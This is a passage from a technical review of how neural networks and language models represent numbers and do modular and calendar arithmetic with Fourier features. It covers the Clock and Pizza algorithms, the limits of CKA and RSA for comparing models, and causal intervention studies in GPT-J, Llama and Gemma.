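The network that inspired the Clock algorithm is thus closer to Pizza on this measure. At frequency 14, orientation reverses only when the inputs are nearly opposite each other, which is also where Pizza's midpoint approaches the centre and its angle becomes unstable. This fits the claim that ordinary attention can produce a largely Pizza-like first layer, but it is not conclusive. Many other maps could have a similar coefficient, and at frequency 42, orientation reverses at 21% of the tested points, which would not happen in an ideal Pizza.

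The result recurs in other training runs, but not for every frequency. Across six runs, 22 of the 30 medians lay between 0.30 and 0.45, while four were above 0.90.

In the main run, the median distortion across frequencies had fallen to 0.39 after 1,400 passes through the training data and was still 0.39 after 40,000. Yet after 2,400 passes, the five key frequencies accounted for only 3% of the variance in the output scores, compared with 97% after 40,000. Low distortion therefore does not mean that the finished circuit has formed.

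Fuentes and colleagues do not think their findings refute Nanda and colleagues, whose account explains how the network handles 113 separate inputs. Distortion depends instead on how the network treats the continuous space between those inputs. At a checkpoint partway through training, distortion also had almost no correlation with how far the correct answer scored above the others. Two networks could therefore give the same answer to every sum and still differ in how they treat the space between inputs.

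### What counts as the same algorithm

The published Clock and Pizza networks have different weights, since one has learned attention and the other has constant attention. But identical weights are too strict a standard for most purposes, because retraining one architecture with a new random seed also changes the weights.

The first-layer geometry of the two networks looks nearly the same, while that of MLP-Concat differs from both. This similarity is more informative than similar embeddings, because the first layer's values are computed from both inputs. But it covers only the first layer, and a later layer could process the same disc differently. At the most abstract level, all of these networks add waves that peak at the correct answer, and the approximate Chinese Remainder procedure describes them well.

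A useful way to compare two networks' algorithms is to test whether an explanation of one correctly predicts how the other responds to an intervention. Both Clock and Pizza predict that deleting a key frequency will hurt accuracy, but only Pizza predicts that a network left with a single circle will fail at particular distances between the inputs. The published networks differ in this single-circle experiment, so calling their algorithms identical overstates their similarity, even if most of their first-layer geometry is shared. Formal measures of equivalence between interpretations also have to specify which differences count.

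### Why the embeddings cannot decide

Examining the embedding table could not have settled the dispute, whichever side is right. Clock and Pizza have the same first step, so both could run on an identical table. The table's Fourier spectrum, probe scores and Fisher ratios would then be identical too, because they depend only on the table and the labels.

The embedding table does not determine the geometry of the first layer either. MLP-Add could produce a disc and MLP-Concat a torus even if both started with the same circles, because the phases φ_i and ψ_i also depend on the weights between the embeddings and the neurons. The table also does not show whether the network follows the abstract procedure, which requires later layers to produce waves that peak at the answer.

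Embeddings can also differ when the computation appears to be the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compared training in small batches with training on all the data at once. The distribution of values in the embedding table differed considerably, but the paper found no other significant difference in the structures the networks learned.

All of this evidence comes from small networks trained only on modular addition, where researchers can test every possible input. The same ambiguity applies to claims that language models add using the Clock algorithm, and language models' embeddings also reflect everything else the models learn about numbers.

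## What similarity between two models' representations can establish

The Clock and Pizza networks can start from the same embeddings and still add in different ways. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers face a more general version of this problem when they compare activity inside brains and networks to find out what they compute. Their comparisons usually keep more information than a Fourier spectrum does, so if these comparisons cannot establish a shared computation, matching spectra cannot either.

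### What spectra and similarity matrices leave out

Suppose the columns of a matrix H are a model's representations of a set of inputs. The representational similarity matrix (RSM) is HᵀH, which contains the inner product of every pair of columns. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Štefánik and colleagues applied to number embeddings, compares two models by correlating their RSMs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced a related score, centered kernel alignment (CKA). Linear CKA subtracts each model's mean representation before computing its RSM, then takes the cosine similarity between the two RSMs, so a score of 1 means these centered RSMs are equal up to scale.

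Rotating all of a model's representations together leaves every inner product unchanged, so the RSM does not record their orientation. A linear classifier can perform equally well on the rotated representations, because its weights can be rotated to match.

The power spectrum discards much more. If G_mn is the inner product of e(m) and e(n), then

‖F_ν‖² = (1/N) Σ G_mn exp(−2πiν(n − m)), where the sum runs over all pairs m, n.

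Every pair of numbers with the same difference n − m gets the same factor, so the spectrum depends only on the total similarity at each distance. For 1,000 numbers, the representational similarity matrix (RSM) has 500,500 distinct entries, while the spectrum has 501 distinct values. The spectrum omits the directions in which the waves lie and their phases, which determine where each wave peaks along the number line.

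Two tables can have identical Fourier spectra but very low similarity as measured by CKA. For example, the round-number table from earlier has the value h at multiples of 10 and 0 elsewhere, while another table has h at numbers ending in 3 and 0 elsewhere. One is a shifted copy of the other, so their spectra are identical and only the phases differ. Their CKA is 1/81, or about 0.01.

Two tables can both embed each number n as A(n mod 10) + B⌊n/10⌋, where A and B are vectors of length 5 that are parallel in one table and perpendicular in the other. Once we subtract each table's mean embedding, as CKA does, these tables also have identical spectra, and their CKA is 0.99. But a linear classifier can find the last digit of every number in the perpendicular table and of at most 10.9% of the numbers in the parallel table. The parallel table has only 109 distinct embeddings, and numbers that share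 an embedding all have different last digits, so a classifier can be right about only one number per embedding. This limit is slightly lower than the general bound of 11.8%.

CKA is high here because it gives more weight to directions with more variance, and the number of complete tens contributes about 100 times as much variance as the last digit. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree, averaged over many decoding tasks. This average can be high even when the readouts disagree completely on one task, such as reading the last digit.

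### One hidden layer, two functions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove in *Not all solutions are created equal* that representation and function can vary independently in two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes a hidden layer h = W₁x from its input x, and then an output y = W₂h.

In a minimal example, the input is two numbers a and b, and W₁ copies them, so the hidden layer is h = (a, b). The network outputs a + b if the readout W₂ is (1, 1) and a − b if it is (1, −1). These two networks have identical hidden layers for every input, so any similarity measure gives a perfect score even though they compute different functions.

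The reverse is just as easy. If we multiply the first hidden coordinate by 10 and divide its readout weight by 10, the adding network still outputs a + b. But the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose representations were at right angles, now have a cosine similarity of 0.98. In general, any invertible matrix Q gives another network with the same function, because

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁.

The RSM stays the same for all inputs if Q is a rotation or reflection, but generally changes otherwise.

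Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 images, plotted together, looked like a picture of two elephants. They required the predicted label of every training image to stay the same, which is weaker than preserving the function exactly because outputs for other images could change.

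Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, change a network's representational similarity matrix (RSM) while holding its whole function fixed. One of their methods adds hidden neurons whose outgoing weights are zero, so they contribute to the RSM but not to the output. A wider network has more room for changes that affect only the RSM. Using small networks trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, they built pairs with exactly the same function and nearly uncorrelated RSMs. They also built pairs with different functions and highly correlated RSMs.

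### How noise restricts the freedom

These constructions show what is possible, but training may favour some solutions over others. Braun and colleagues therefore asked which networks still work well under noise. If the noise affects only the inputs, the added error depends on the product W₂W₁ and is the same for every choice of Q. Error on new data is also the same for every Q, so neither robustness to input noise nor generalisation determines the hidden representation.

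Noise in the weights has a different effect. Noise in W₂ causes larger errors when the hidden activity is large, and noise in W₁ causes larger errors when the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the inputs. The networks that minimise this sum can differ only by a rotation or reflection of their hidden layer, apart from directions that the inputs never use. They therefore all have the same RSM.

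The best adding network stores only the sum. If a and b vary independently and by the same amount, storing only the sum lowers the minimum of the expression above by about 29% compared with storing both numbers separately. The best subtracting network stores only the difference, so the two RSMs are no longer alike. Even so, the RSM does not completely determine the function, because a network that outputs −(a + b) has the same RSM as the adder.

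Braun and colleagues found that adding useless neurons to digit-recognition networks, or rescaling existing ones, made accuracy fall faster under weight noise. Theiss and colleagues prove that choosing the solutions with the smallest norm can also restore a unique geometry in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Weight decay, used to train most language models, also favours small weights. Similarity between trained models may therefore be more informative than the constructed examples suggest, although no proof covers a deep transformer.

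### Symmetry among numbers on a ring

Similarity scores can also differ when two networks perform the same task equally well. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, study inputs that lie on a ring. Their simplest network has four neurons with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. For an input at angle x, neuron i has the activity ReLU(cos(x − θ_i)), where θ_i is its preferred direction, the direction it responds to most strongly.

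The ring does not determine the first neuron's preferred direction, so we can call its angle φ. A linear readout can recover the input's coordinates exactly for every φ. But for inputs 90 degrees apart, the inner product of the representations is sin φ cos φ, which rises from 0 at φ = 0 to ½ at φ = 45 degrees. The RSM changes because turning the neurons' preferred directions does not, in general, rotate their activity vectors.

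The same thing can happen with numbers modulo 10, which lie 36 degrees apart. If φ = 0, the representations of 0 and 1 have an inner product of 0.81, while those of 2 and 3 have 0.90. Turning the neurons back by two steps raises the inner product of 0 and 1 to 0.90. Both networks are equally useful for addition modulo 10, because shifting one input by two steps shifts every answer by two steps. Comparing power spectra is safer here, because such a shift changes only the phases.

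Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth stress that this equivalence holds only for tasks that respect the symmetry. Parity, for example, can break it. Suppose the inputs are the four residue classes modulo 4, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. With φ = 0, each class activates its own neuron, so a linear classifier can tell odd from even. With φ = 45 degrees, the mean of classes 0 and 2 equals the mean of classes 1 and 3, so no linear classifier can separate them. Ordinary text also breaks the symmetry between numbers, because people treat 10 differently from 13.

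The effect also shrinks as the number of neurons grows. If n is a multiple of 4 and the neurons have evenly spaced directions, the similarity between two inputs can vary with φ by at most (2/n) tan(π/n). This is 0.5 for four neurons, about 0.10 for eight and less than 0.001 for 128. But training can reduce the effective number of neurons. In one run, 15 neurons gradually lined up along four directions, and the RSM kept drifting.

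A larger experiment used 1,000 networks trained to reproduce rotated versions of a single image. CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their values of φ grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The networks' reconstruction error showed no clear relation to φ.

### When similarity does guarantee something

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two representations similar if each can be reconstructed from the other, and prove that the same tasks can then be solved from both. This result seems to contradict Braun and colleagues.

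The linear case extends the earlier point that a classifier can undo an invertible matrix by adjusting its weights. If e₂(n) = Me₁(n) + c for every number n, a classifier with weights w and constant b on the second table gives exactly the same scores as one with weights Mᵀw and constant w · c + b on the first. If a map of the same form also takes e₂(n) to e₁(n), every classifier on the first table likewise has an equivalent on the second.

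The adding and subtracting networks fit this theorem. Both hidden layers are (a, b), so a decoder can recover the sum and the difference from either layer, even though each network outputs only one of the two. The "functional similarity" that Almudévar and Ortega prove means that the same information is available to a suitable decoder. Braun and colleagues instead consider what a network's own readout does. The theorem also holds for two hidden layers related by an invertible Q, although their RSMs can differ greatly.

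Harvey and Lipshutz likewise explain CKA in terms of what can be decoded. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) observes that RSA, CKA and related measures were never meant to establish that two systems use the same mechanism or circuit.

The theorem assumes that each table can be reconstructed from the other, and equal spectra do not guarantee this. In the earlier example, 1 and 10 have the same embedding in the parallel table, so no map can recover the perpendicular table from it. The perpendicular table does determine the parallel one, which is why the theorem requires reconstruction in both directions.

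Applying the theorem to real embedding tables requires care because, if the definition of similarity allows arbitrary maps, any two tables that give every number a distinct embedding count as similar, even if one is random. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* rejects mutual information as a similarity measure for a related reason, since any invertible transformation leaves it unchanged.

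Restricting the maps to linear ones does not solve the problem, because in 1,024 dimensions a linear map can fit any targets, just as a linear probe can fit any labels. By that standard, even the transformer and LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained would count as similar, so the map, like a probe, must also work on held-out numbers. If such a map took the LSTM's embeddings to the transformer's, applying the transformer's probe to the mapped embeddings would recover the last digits of new numbers from the LSTM's embeddings. Probes on the LSTM stay near chance, so such a map probably does not exist.

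Almudévar and Ortega tested their theory on 58 image-recognition models with 12,459 comparisons between layers. As reconstruction approached perfection, the probability that one model's layer could replace the other's with little loss of accuracy approached 1. Layers could often replace each other even when reconstruction was poor, because a task may need only part of the information. In fully connected networks, CKA followed reconstruction closely (R² = 0.94), but the proof does not cover CKA. The experiments included no transformers or language models.

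### Sixteen language models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for the same gap in language models. They tested the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that different models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They used 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Most comparisons cover the 91 pairs among 14 of the models.

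| Comparison | CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models with random weights | 0.864 |

The comparison with untrained models is the most useful for interpreting a CKA score, because untrained models cannot solve these problems, yet their representations are more similar by CKA than those of trained models. High CKA can therefore come from the architecture and the inputs, even when the models share no method for solving the problems.

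Usama and Chang define the decision point as the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The large drop in similarity after that layer suggests that models differ more in how they produce an answer than in how they represent the input, but the exact size of the drop depends on this definition.

The models were also more alike on hard problems than on easy ones, except in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics allows few correct procedures, so successful models have to use similar ones, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. Models can also learn several different circuits for modular addition, which counts against the explanation, at least at the level of detail that distinguishes Clock from Pizza.

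Usama and Chang's causal experiment is less convincing. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness reached 66% accuracy on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the probe used, only 1.5% of answers changed. But this test used the five problems that all 14 models had solved, which gives at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one answer. With 224 problems, the share rose to 5.5%.

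Even a precise figure near zero would not rule out that the models use their shared representations. The deleted directions predict whether an answer will be right, which is different from the information needed to work it out. A model could have an internal signal of difficulty that it doesn't use to calculate the answer, while using other shared directions throughout the calculation.

The reported CKA of 0.000 for the embedding layer is little evidence about number embeddings, because Usama and Chang measured representations at the last token of each prompt. If every prompt ended with the same token, each model's embeddings would be identical across prompts, and subtracting their mean would leave nothing to compare.

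### From similar representations to equivalent interpretations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask when representational similarity can show that two models follow the same procedure. They define an interpretation as a simplified causal description of a model, and its implementations as all the detailed circuits that fit that description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

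Their test creates variants of each model by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task, then checks whether each model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, neither should be consistently closer, and the congruity score is near 1. If the model's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

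Sun and Toneva first applied this test to transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 models for each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test detected differences that accuracy could not.

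They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on choosing the right name to complete a sentence, a task for which earlier work had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

Their theory gives bounds in both directions. Let D be the distance between the two sets of implementations and d the error when each model's representations are predicted linearly from the other's. Under several assumptions about how representations relate to circuits,

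(d − s)/(L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + s.

Here s combines the difference between the models' outputs with the errors in relating their layers linearly to those outputs. L measures how sharply representations can change when a circuit changes slightly, and ω measures how much of the circuit the representations do not capture. Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation.

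A large d can therefore establish that two interpretations differ, but a small d does not establish that they are close unless the other terms are small too. Even if d, s and ω are all zero, the upper bound is κ₁ + κ₂, which is large for abstract descriptions such as "adding with waves" because very different circuits can implement them.

The bounds are also of little use for number embeddings. They assume that a linear map can approximately predict the output from each layer's representation, and the representation from the output. In modular addition, the answer is not a linear function of the embeddings of a and b, and it does not determine which a and b produced it, so s is large at the embedding layer.

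Congruity avoids some of these limits by comparing later representations across many variants. But to make the variants, researchers must first use causal intervention to find which components matter for the task.

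## Whether language models use their Fourier directions

A language model can store a number's last digit in directions that a linear probe reads perfectly, without using those directions to answer questions. Suppose a hidden state records parity twice, as h = (p, p), where p is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, and the later layers read only the first coordinate. A probe on the second coordinate is always right, but deleting that coordinate leaves every answer unchanged. Training a probe on both coordinates doesn't reveal which one the later layers read, because the usual penalty on large weights leads the probe to weight them equally.

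To find out which coordinate matters, researchers have to intervene on the hidden state.

### Removing, steering and swapping

The simplest edit deletes all variation along a unit vector v by replacing the state h with h − (v · h)v. If answers get worse in the expected way, the model probably needed something stored along v. Deletion can also do damage by giving the later layers a state unlike those in training, so the experiment needs to compare the result with deleting other directions of similar variance.

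Steering sets the model's state along a direction to a chosen value. On a Fourier plane with period T, the number n lies at an angle of 360n/T degrees, so rotating the state to the angle for another number n′ should change the answer to match. The state usually has to be rotated in several planes at once, because 2 and 12, for example, have the same angle on a plane with period 10.

A third method copies values from a real run of the model on another prompt. In distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, an optimizer learns which subspace to copy. Let h_o be the hidden state for the original prompt and h_c the state for a second, counterfactual prompt. The edited state is

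h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o),

where R is a d × k matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. Inside the k-dimensional subspace that these columns span, the edited state has the coordinates of the counterfactual prompt. Everywhere else it keeps those of the original.

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only R, until the model's output after the swap matches that of a proposed algorithm after the same swap. Suppose the original prompt is "two months after April", the other is "six months after October", and R should isolate the starting month. The swap should then produce the answer to "two months after October", which is December. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

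### Effects that only the edit produces

Because DAS searches for directions that change the output, it can find some that the model does not normally use. For example, suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 and records parity, but it has no effect on the later layers. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, but a nonzero value would change the output. If R has the single column (1, 1)/√2, the R coordinates of an original state (−1, 0) and a counterfactual state (1, 0) differ by √2. Swapping in the counterfactual coordinate therefore adds (1, 1) to the original state, giving (0, 1), and the output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0.

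The second coordinate is now 1 and the answer changes, because the edit has carried information from a coordinate that the model doesn't use into one that is normally inactive. This makes it look as if the model normally uses this subspace to get parity, when it doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this possibility in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues disputed that label in a reply the next year.

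Testing on held-out prompts from the same task doesn't rule out the illusion, because the same edit works on them too. Stronger evidence comes from applying a subspace or probe to a task it was not trained on, or from finding the weights that read and write the subspace. A successful swap near the end of the network may only replace an answer that earlier layers have already computed.

### Filtering frequencies in GPT-2

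Zhou and colleagues provided the first causal evidence in 2024, using a version of GPT-2-XL they had fine-tuned on addition. Each attention or MLP layer adds a vector to the hidden state, and multiplying that vector by the output matrix shows how much it raises or lowers the score of every candidate answer. Zhou and colleagues arranged these contributions in numerical order of the answers and took their Fourier transform. GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, so waves in the scores depend directly on waves in the number embeddings.

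Low frequencies give the approximate size of the answer, and high frequencies separate nearby numbers. For example, a broad hill of scores centred on 108 hardly separates 107 from 108. A wave of period 10 separates them clearly but gives 98, 108 and 118 the same score. Adding the two gives 108 the highest score.

In the fine-tuned model, MLP layers mainly supplied the low frequencies and attention layers the high ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering frequencies out of each type of layer. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed low frequencies from the MLPs or high frequencies from attention, but hardly changed when they removed high frequencies from the MLPs or low frequencies from attention. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, many wrong answers had the right last digit but were off by a multiple of 10, a pattern that a general loss of ability would not produce.

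They also trained models on addition from random initial weights. These models relied on low frequencies and were less accurate, but giving a randomly initialised model the pretrained token embeddings restored its performance. This shows that something in the embeddings helps, but it doesn't isolate the periodic part, because the transplant also includes numerical order, size and everything else in the table. Removing only the periodic components before the transplant would be a sharper test.

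### Helices in GPT-J, and a rival account

Fine-tuning might have created the mechanism that Zhou and colleagues found. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, therefore studied three pretrained models without further training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to add two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the hidden state for the number a as

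h_a = C B(a)ᵀ, where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)],

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The straight-line term stretches each circle into a helix, and linear regression supplies the matrix C. They chose the period of 100 partly because people count in tens, so its presence in the formula is an assumption as well as a finding.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum a′ + b, replaced the hidden state at a′ with the fitted state for a, and measured how much the score of the answer a + b rose. The table compares the helix with the real hidden state, the nine principal components, and a polynomial that also has nine terms. Each entry is the largest average rise at any layer.

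| Task | Real state | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real hidden state and did better than the directions of greatest variance. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so having nine adjustable terms does not explain the result. Deleting the helix directions hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole hidden state.

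For the last three tasks, the principal components do better than the helix, and for division even the polynomial does as well. The number tokens therefore contain information that the helix misses, and how much this matters depends on the task. The helix fit was much less effective on the raw token embeddings than after the first layer. In GPT-J, at least, the first layer partly creates the waves that addition uses, so the spectrum of the embedding table alone doesn't describe them.

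Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through the model:

- A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
- The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
- The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the answers.

At some layers, a helix for a + b with nine terms fitted the last token's state better than 27 principal components did. "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" takes this as strong evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. But the small Pizza networks also end up with a point at the angle of a + b, without using Clock's multiplication. The helix for the answer is therefore better evidence that the models add using waves than that they use Clock in particular.

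Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues give a rival account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025). They traced arithmetic to a sparse set of neurons. Each fires when the input meets a simple condition, such as one of the numbers lying in a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit. On this view, a model reaches the right answer without any single algorithm, because many such heuristics raise that answer's score.

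The two accounts may conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires whenever a sum ends in 4 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but ten such neurons, one for each last digit, could together place the answer on a circle of period 10. The accounts still predict different effects from removing a neuron. If the model uses the circle, the answer's angle should shift a little for many sums. If the heuristics work separately, errors should concentrate on the sums that fit the missing rule.

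### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

The strongest evidence that a language model uses Fourier directions comes from questions that don't look like addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Its hidden states at the word "August" also contain a circle of twelve months, so it could in principle have moved halfway round that circle instead.

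They used DAS at the last token of the prompt, separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the number of steps worked in 93% to 99% of cases for the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after that MLP, the accuracy of swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer became possible, with an accuracy of 85% for months and at least 94% for the other tasks. The sum therefore seems to form at this point. The evidence is weaker for ordinary addition, where swapping a single input worked in only 62% to 64% of cases even before the MLP.

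The model does not appear to use the twelve-month circle for the addition itself. A circular probe could not reliably find the circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer became available. The circle may still help the model choose the final word.

To test the explanation further, Feucht and colleagues copied states between tasks. If the explanation was right, copying the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months should have made the model answer "February". At layer 18, this kind of copying worked in at least 40% of cases in all three tasks. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without any edit.

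In the reverse swap, copying the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model output 14 or 114 in most cases, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different outputs, although both lead to September. These sums would share a position on a circle of period 12, but they lie at 324 and 36 degrees on a circle of period 10.

The odd answer 114 also fits a code with base-10 periods. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for months. A more specific explanation is that 14 and 114 have the same angle on waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, because they differ by 100, a multiple of each period. The model would need other information to tell them apart.

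#### Steering months with probes for sums

For each period, Feucht and colleagues trained two linear probes to predict the cosine and sine of a + b from the hidden state in ordinary addition. They then used the same probes to steer questions about months, weekdays and hours. If the two probes give the coordinates ĉ and ŝ, the distance from the centre is r = √(ĉ² + ŝ²), and steering to n′ moves the coordinates to

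αr (cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T)).

For example, "four months after March" has the sum 3 + 4 = 7. Steering the sum to 6 means changing the angle in the period-5 plane from 144 to 72 degrees and the angle in the period-10 plane from 252 to 216 degrees, with similar changes for the other periods. The answer should then change from July to June.

Averaged over all prompts, probability moved to the intended answers in every task. This is good evidence because the probes were never trained on a month, weekday or hour, so they could not have picked up directions specific to those questions. However, the result required a scaling factor α of 10, which puts the state about ten times as far from the centre of each plane as usual. Feucht and colleagues report average probabilities but no overall success rate. Results also varied between prompts, with steering working well for "seven months after January"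 and mostly failing for "three months after January". An equally large edit along random planes would show how much of the effect depends on the size of the edit.

It is also unclear which number the model assigns to each weekday. The swaps between tasks fitted best with Monday as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0, a choice for which Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation. The two results are compatible, though. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and the weekday experiment steered only periods 2, 5 and 10, which cannot distinguish 10 from 0.

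#### The neurons that do the adding

Feucht and colleagues also identified the weights involved, which makes an illusion like the one described above less likely. They selected the neurons in layer 18's MLP whose output weights point most strongly into the subspace that DAS had found for the answers to sums. Only 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, passed their threshold. The table shows the effect of setting the activity of these neurons to zero, and of doing the same to all the others in that MLP instead.

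| Task | Unchanged model (%) | Only the 28 neurons active (%) | The 28 neurons removed (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 days ahead | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months, 1 to 12 months ahead | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours, 1 to 24 hours ahead | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |

Removing these 28 neurons reduces accuracy far more than removing over 14,000 others. The selection used only addition, but the same neurons matter for all four tasks. Accuracy stays well above chance without them, so the model must have other ways to compute the answer.

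The neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps of the sum, and each group writes to the Fourier plane with the same period. Two of the neurons handle parity, and removing just those two moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. This is the error we would expect if the model uses its period-2 direction to tell odd sums from even ones.

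Each of Llama's MLP neurons multiplies two values computed from the hidden state, called the gate and the up projection. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one value that depends mainly on the starting hour, a, and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add, b. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the multiplication helps combine a and b, and multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b does produce a wave in a + b, along with one in a − b. GPT-J's MLP neurons have no gate, so the two models can both represent the answer on a helix but differ in the step that produces this representation.

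In Llama, tasks involving months, hours and sums share a computation in a fairly strong sense, since they use the same neurons and one task's state can replace another's. Feucht and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not exist in other models, and they did not study how Llama converts the sum into a month.

### Llama and Gemma

A later study, *Beyond the Readout*, supports that caution. It used DAS to find the subspaces that control the answers to addition and subtraction in Gemma 4 12B, and repeated part of the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. It then ranked the directions inside each subspace by how closely they align with the Fourier planes, and swapped only the 11 closest.

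| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the learned subspace | 16 | 22 |
| Effect recovered by the 11 most Fourier-aligned directions | about 84% | about 23% |
| Effect recovered by the other directions alone | little | about 7% |
| Mean squared cosine between those 11 directions and the Fourier planes | 13.1% | 2.6% |
| Fourier steering that makes the intended number the top answer | 52% | about 5% |

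The steering results are the clearest, because about 5% is roughly chance in that test. Steering failed in Gemma at every layer and prompt position the study tried, so the failure is probably not due to a poor choice of layer or position.

The figures of 84% and 23% are harder to compare. Eleven directions make up 69% of Llama's subspace but only half of Gemma's, so some difference would be likely even if the waves were equally important in both. We also can't add up the shares, because in Gemma swapping each half separately recovers a total of about 30% of the effect, while swapping both together recovers all of it. The remaining 70% can't be attributed to either half alone.

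Even in Llama, the "Fourier-aligned" directions lie mostly outside the Fourier planes. Their mean squared cosine of 13.1% corresponds to a typical angle of about 69 degrees. The overlap is still far above the roughly 0.5% expected for random directions in either model.

The difference may arise because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, while Llama can write 52 as a single token. *Beyond the Readout* divides Gemma's subspace into 9 directions that affect the next digit and 13 that the output layer cannot read directly. For written addition, removing the directions that separate the ten digits reduced the success rate of a full swap from 83% to about 1%. Removing nine random directions reduced it to 63%.

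The other 13 directions hold the number for later use. In one test, the study set them to the value for a number with the same first digit as the intended answer, such as 57 in place of 52. The model still wrote the shared first digit, but its top prediction for the next digit matched the substituted number in 77.6% of cases. An edit must therefore reach both groups of directions to change Gemma's whole answer, whereas Llama produces the answer as a single token. Comparing two models that differ only in their tokenizer would show whether this difference explains the weaker role of the Fourier planes.

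### Different directions for text and images

Gemma can also read a sum from a picture. Its hidden states develop periodic structure for the answer in both cases, but the Fourier planes for the two kinds of input barely overlap, so a comparison of spectra could wrongly suggest that the model represents the answer in the same way. *Beyond the Readout* found a mean overlap of 0.0076 for addition, on a scale where 1 means that one plane contains the other. Two random planes in Gemma's 3,840-dimensional hidden state would average about 0.0005, so the overlap is above chance but tiny.

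The study then tested whether subspaces learned with DAS transfer between text and images. It scored each transfer on a scale where 0% is the effect of a random subspace and 100% is the effect of the subspace learned for the kind of input being tested. Reusing a subspace unchanged for the same operation scored 53.2%. The study next fitted one rotation and one scaling factor between the two subspaces and tested them on sums held out from the fit.

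| Map between the subspaces for text and images | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| None (direct reuse) | 53.2% |
| Scaling only | 0.6% |
| Rotation only | 71.8% |
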